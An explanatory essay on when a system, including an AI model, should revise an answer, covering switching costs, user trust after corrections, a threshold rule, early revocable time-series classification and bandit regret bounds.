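The company that runs a system pays for the extra computation, including the tokens a model generates after its last switch. Changing models can also take time and bandwidth. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of small servers that can hold only a few prediction models and must download any others. Revisions also take up readers' attention. Erasure measures how many words they may have to reread, and *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) notes that changing a website's content too often can annoy its users.

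When a system changes its answer, people and programs that have acted on the old one can lose work. *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research* (2022) defines this loss as the cost of tasks that were done for the old decision and can't be reused for the new one. Suppose answer A calls for tasks 1, 2 and 3, and answer B calls for tasks 1 and 4. Switching from A to B after task 1 wastes nothing, but switching after task 2 wastes task 2. If the system later returns to A, task 2 may become useful again, unless its result has gone out of date. The cost of a change depends on when it happens and which decisions came before it.

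An update can also make users' knowledge of a system's mistakes out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment in which people labelled objects as defective or not with advice from an AI. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version made different kinds of errors from the old one, the teams did worse than they would have without the update, because people had to relearn when to trust the advice. Updates that avoided these new errors, known as negative flips, improved the teams' results.

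Some actions cannot be undone, and they may harm people who never saw the answer. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings, which relied on uncertain weather forecasts and was final. The paper contrasts this with a car that travels at 120 km/h and detects a dark shape 300 metres ahead. The shape has a 0.8% chance of being an obstacle, so the car brakes, then releases the brake when its radar comes within range and finds nothing. Braking makes sense if a collision is more than 124 times as bad as braking for no reason, even though the car will nearly always reverse its decision.

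### How revisions affect trust

A developer can lose users who stop trusting its system, and those users are harmed if they start to ignore good answers. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether the source of a correction matters. They recruited 120 people to talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew, from a second chatbot presented as an expert, or from a webpage.

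| Who corrected the claim | Trust in Drew (1–7) | Drew's perceived expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the claim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The differences in belief were not statistically significant, so the three corrections seem to have worked about equally well. But people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. Their design can't establish this, because no group saw the error without a correction and no group saw an error-free Drew. The experiment also covered only one mistake, and people may react differently to a chatbot that corrects itself every few minutes.

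The journalism site Nieman Lab describes a study in which researchers showed 2,862 people a simulated Twitter feed with a false report from a news organisation. Those who saw a correction had more accurate beliefs but trusted the organisation less.

The best evidence on whether changing an answer is worse than being wrong comes from weather forecasts. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes three experiments in which students decided whether to close schools. They saw a snow forecast two days ahead, another one day ahead, and then the actual snowfall. The forecasts either changed or stayed the same, and the second was either right or wrong. The first two rows of the table give effect sizes (Cohen's d), and the last two give average trust on a six-point scale.

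| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust from changing | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Loss of trust from being wrong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Trust when the forecast changed and was right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Trust when the forecast stayed the same and was wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust more than changed forecasts did in all three experiments. The gap was smallest in Experiment 3, which made the fairest comparison because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch threshold for closing schools. In that experiment, the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The experiments still give forecasters little reason to withhold a more accurate forecast for the sake of consistency.

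The students also treated a change as a sign of uncertainty. In Experiment 2, when the latest forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not.

People who see a chatbot change its answer may check it more carefully. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 16 people who answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. One asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. When ChatGPT changed the car's date from 2008 to 2006, this person checked the details over three more rounds and reached the right answer. Some loss of trust was probably healthy in this group, since participants in the first part of the study submitted ChatGPT's first answer in nine of the 13 cases where it was wrong.

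Users may not notice when a new version is worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it perform worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure.

### The switching threshold

Suppose a question has two possible answers, an error costs L, and a change costs c. The system currently answers A, and new evidence gives B a probability of q. The expected costs are

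keep A: qL,

switch to B: (1 − q)L + c.

Switching is cheaper when

q > 1/2 + c/(2L).

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of L = 10, changing the answer from A to B adds a loss of c = 1, and either A or B is right, with probability q that it is B. The system should switch only if q exceeds 0.55. At q = 0.53, the expected loss is 5.3 for keeping A and 5.7 for switching, so the system should keep A even though B is more likely to be right. At q = 0.6, the expected losses are 6 and 5, so it should switch. If c equals L, switching never reduces the expected loss. With more than two possible answers, B's probability must exceed A's by more than c/L.

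The same rule makes it harder to switch back. Once the system has switched to B, it returns to A only if A's probability rises above 0.55 and B's falls below 0.45. While both probabilities are between 0.45 and 0.55, the system keeps its last answer. Two systems that assign the same probabilities can therefore give opposite answers if their previous answers differed.

A user who sees only the answer can also miss changes in the system's belief. With c = 6, the threshold is 0.8, so the probability of B could swing repeatedly between 0.21 and 0.79 without changing the answer.

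Even a small margin prevents most of the changes caused by a belief hovering around one half. The calibrated reasoner described earlier starts with a probability of 0.5, which moves up or down by 0.01 until it reaches 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it changes its answer about 25 times on average (half the earlier figure, because it now keeps its last answer at exactly 0.5). If c = 1, those changes cost 25, as much as two and a half errors. With thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45, it changes its answer about four times on average. Smaller steps would raise the first average without limit, but the second could never exceed five.

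This reasoner could do even better by waiting to answer until its probability reached 0 or 1. The threshold rule doesn't include waiting as an option because it accounts for neither the cost of delay nor future evidence.

### Early classification with revisions

Achenchabe and colleagues include delay in a problem called early and revocable time-series classification. A system receives measurements one at a time, such as a patient's heart rate, and must label the whole series before it is complete. It may change the label later. If it gives the labels ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ at times t₁, …, tₖ and the true label is y, its total cost is

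C_error(ŷₖ, y) + C_delay(tₖ) + Σ C_change(ŷᵢ, ŷᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to k − 1.

Suppose an error costs 1, a change costs 0.05, and delay costs 0.1 times the fraction of the series seen at the last decision. A system that answers A after 20% of the series and switches to the correct answer, B, after 60% incurs a total cost of 0.11, with 0.06 for delay and 0.05 for the change. Keeping A would have cost 1.02. Waiting until 60% and then answering B would have cost 0.06. Achenchabe and colleagues prove that, with hindsight, a single well-timed decision never costs more than a sequence of revisions, so revising is useful only because the system can't know the best time in advance.

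The formula doesn't directly account for the harm a wrong answer causes before it is revised. A patient who takes the wrong medicine for a week may suffer even if the final diagnosis is right.

Their method changes its answer only if three conditions hold:

1. The classifier's current prediction differs from the last decision.
2. The expected cost of deciding now is no higher than the expected cost of deciding at any later time.
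3. The expected total cost with the new answer, including the change, is lower than with the old one.

The second condition gives the system a reason to wait. Suppose again that L = 10 and c = 1, and that B has a probability of 0.6, a decisive test is on its way, and only the final answer can cause an error. Switching now costs 1, plus a 40% chance of another 1 to switch back, for an average of 1.4. Waiting for the test costs 0.5, plus a 60% chance of 1 to switch, for an average of 1.1. Waiting has the lower average cost even though 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.55. Switching at once is better only when B's probability exceeds 0.75.

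To estimate future costs, the method groups training examples by the classifier's confidence and learns how that confidence usually develops. Achenchabe and colleagues tested it on 34 datasets with two possible labels, setting the cost of an error at 1 and varying the costs of delay and change from 0.0001 to 1. They compared it with one method that could not revise and another that could revise but ignored the cost of changes.

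Revising the first decision would have helped in only 3% of cases when the maximum delay cost was 0.0025, and in 8% when it was 0.025. Both revising methods still had significantly lower average costs than the irrevocable method over a wide range of settings. Their advantage disappeared when a change cost more than about 0.1, a tenth of the cost of an error. In almost a third of the cost combinations, the method that accounted for the cost of changes did significantly better than the one that ignored it.

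According to *Open challenges*, written the following year, no other known method assigned a cost to changes. The paper recommends delaying decisions that the system will probably revoke and making lasting ones sooner. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2022), in *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?*, extended early classification to data with no fixed end, such as readings from a machine that may break down. Their work addresses when to make a prediction about each moment, not when to revise one.

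### When a system must switch to learn

In the cases discussed so far, the evidence arrives regardless of which answer the system gives. But a company that uses one of two models may get feedback only on the one it has deployed, so it has to switch to find out whether the other is better.

Researchers in online learning study this as a repeated choice. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of several options and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Each switch to a different option adds 1 to its total loss. Its regret is this total minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. The table shows how the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee grows with T, leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of options.

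| What the learner sees | Free switching | Costly switching |
|---|---|---|
| The losses of all options | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Only the chosen option's loss | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |

Over a million rounds, T^(1/2) is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Switching costs matter so much in the last case because they "put a price on information" (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026, *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*). A learner that sees every loss can compare the options without switching, which lets algorithms such as Follow the Lazy Leader switch rarely.

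*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains why a learner that sees only the loss of the option it chose can't avoid the higher regret. An opponent makes all the losses drift up and down together but keeps one option better by about T^(−1/3) per round, which is 0.01 when T, the number of rounds, is a million. A low loss might then mean that the learner has the better option or that all losses are currently low, and only switching helps it tell which. To detect such a small gap, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 switches, which cost 10,000 in total. If it switches far less often, it can't identify the better option and loses around 0.01 per round, which also adds up to the order of 10,000.

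If the drift were independent noise in each round, the learner could average many losses from one option, switch once, and average many from the other. An ordinary random walk would prevent this but would soon leave the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues used a walk that takes steps on many time scales at once, which let them prove the lower bound for losses within that range.

A simple method nearly matches the bound. The learner divides a million rounds into 10,000 blocks of 100 and keeps one option throughout each block, so it switches fewer than 10,000 times. A standard algorithm that treats each block as one round has regret of about √10,000 = 100 blocks, or 10,000 rounds. In November 2026, Gan proved that the best possible regret is slightly lower, by a factor of about (log T)^(2/3). Gan's algorithm switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to losses observed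 just before and after a switch.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues worked out which kinds of feedback preserve the lower rate. For every pair of options, using at least one of the two must reveal the losses of both. Three options in a circle meet this condition if each reveals its own loss and that of the next, although none reveals all three. A company could meet it by running the unused model on the same requests in the background and scoring both sets of answers. This would take more computation, but the company could compare the models without a switch that users could see.

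### Four policies and where they fail

**Answering late** avoids most revisions and works well when delay does little harm. It fails when people need to act before the evidence is complete, as with the car's emergency brake. It also gives users nothing to plan around while they wait.

**Answering with a probability** lets the system report small changes in confidence without reversing its answer, and users can weigh the consequences for themselves. But the user or another program must then decide when to switch actions. This approach also fails if the probabilities are badly calibrated. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports an experiment in which people bet on whether an AI was right. After seeing confident but wrong answers, they bet an average of 5 cents instead of 7 and got 78% of bets right instead of 89%. Burgeno likewise found no benefit from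 unreliable probabilities in Experiment 1, but reliable probabilities led to better decisions in a fourth experiment, which used realistic forecasts.

Revising freely suits a draft that nobody has used yet, because a change then requires little more than computation. The policy fails when the system's belief stays near one half and each change wastes someone's work, because the system may switch dozens of times on evidence that barely favours either side.

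Revising only past a margin prevents most of those switches, but someone has to estimate the costs to set the margin. If it is too wide, the system keeps answers it should have dropped, and an arbitrary first answer can last a long time. The right margin also varies between users, because a change may do no harm to someone who has not yet acted on an answer but a lot to someone who has built a week's work on it. If the system learns only about the option it is using, it may never get the evidence that would justify a switch. If it does get that evidence, showing the current probability beside the answer would at least let users see when the system's belief has changed, provided the probability is well calibrated.
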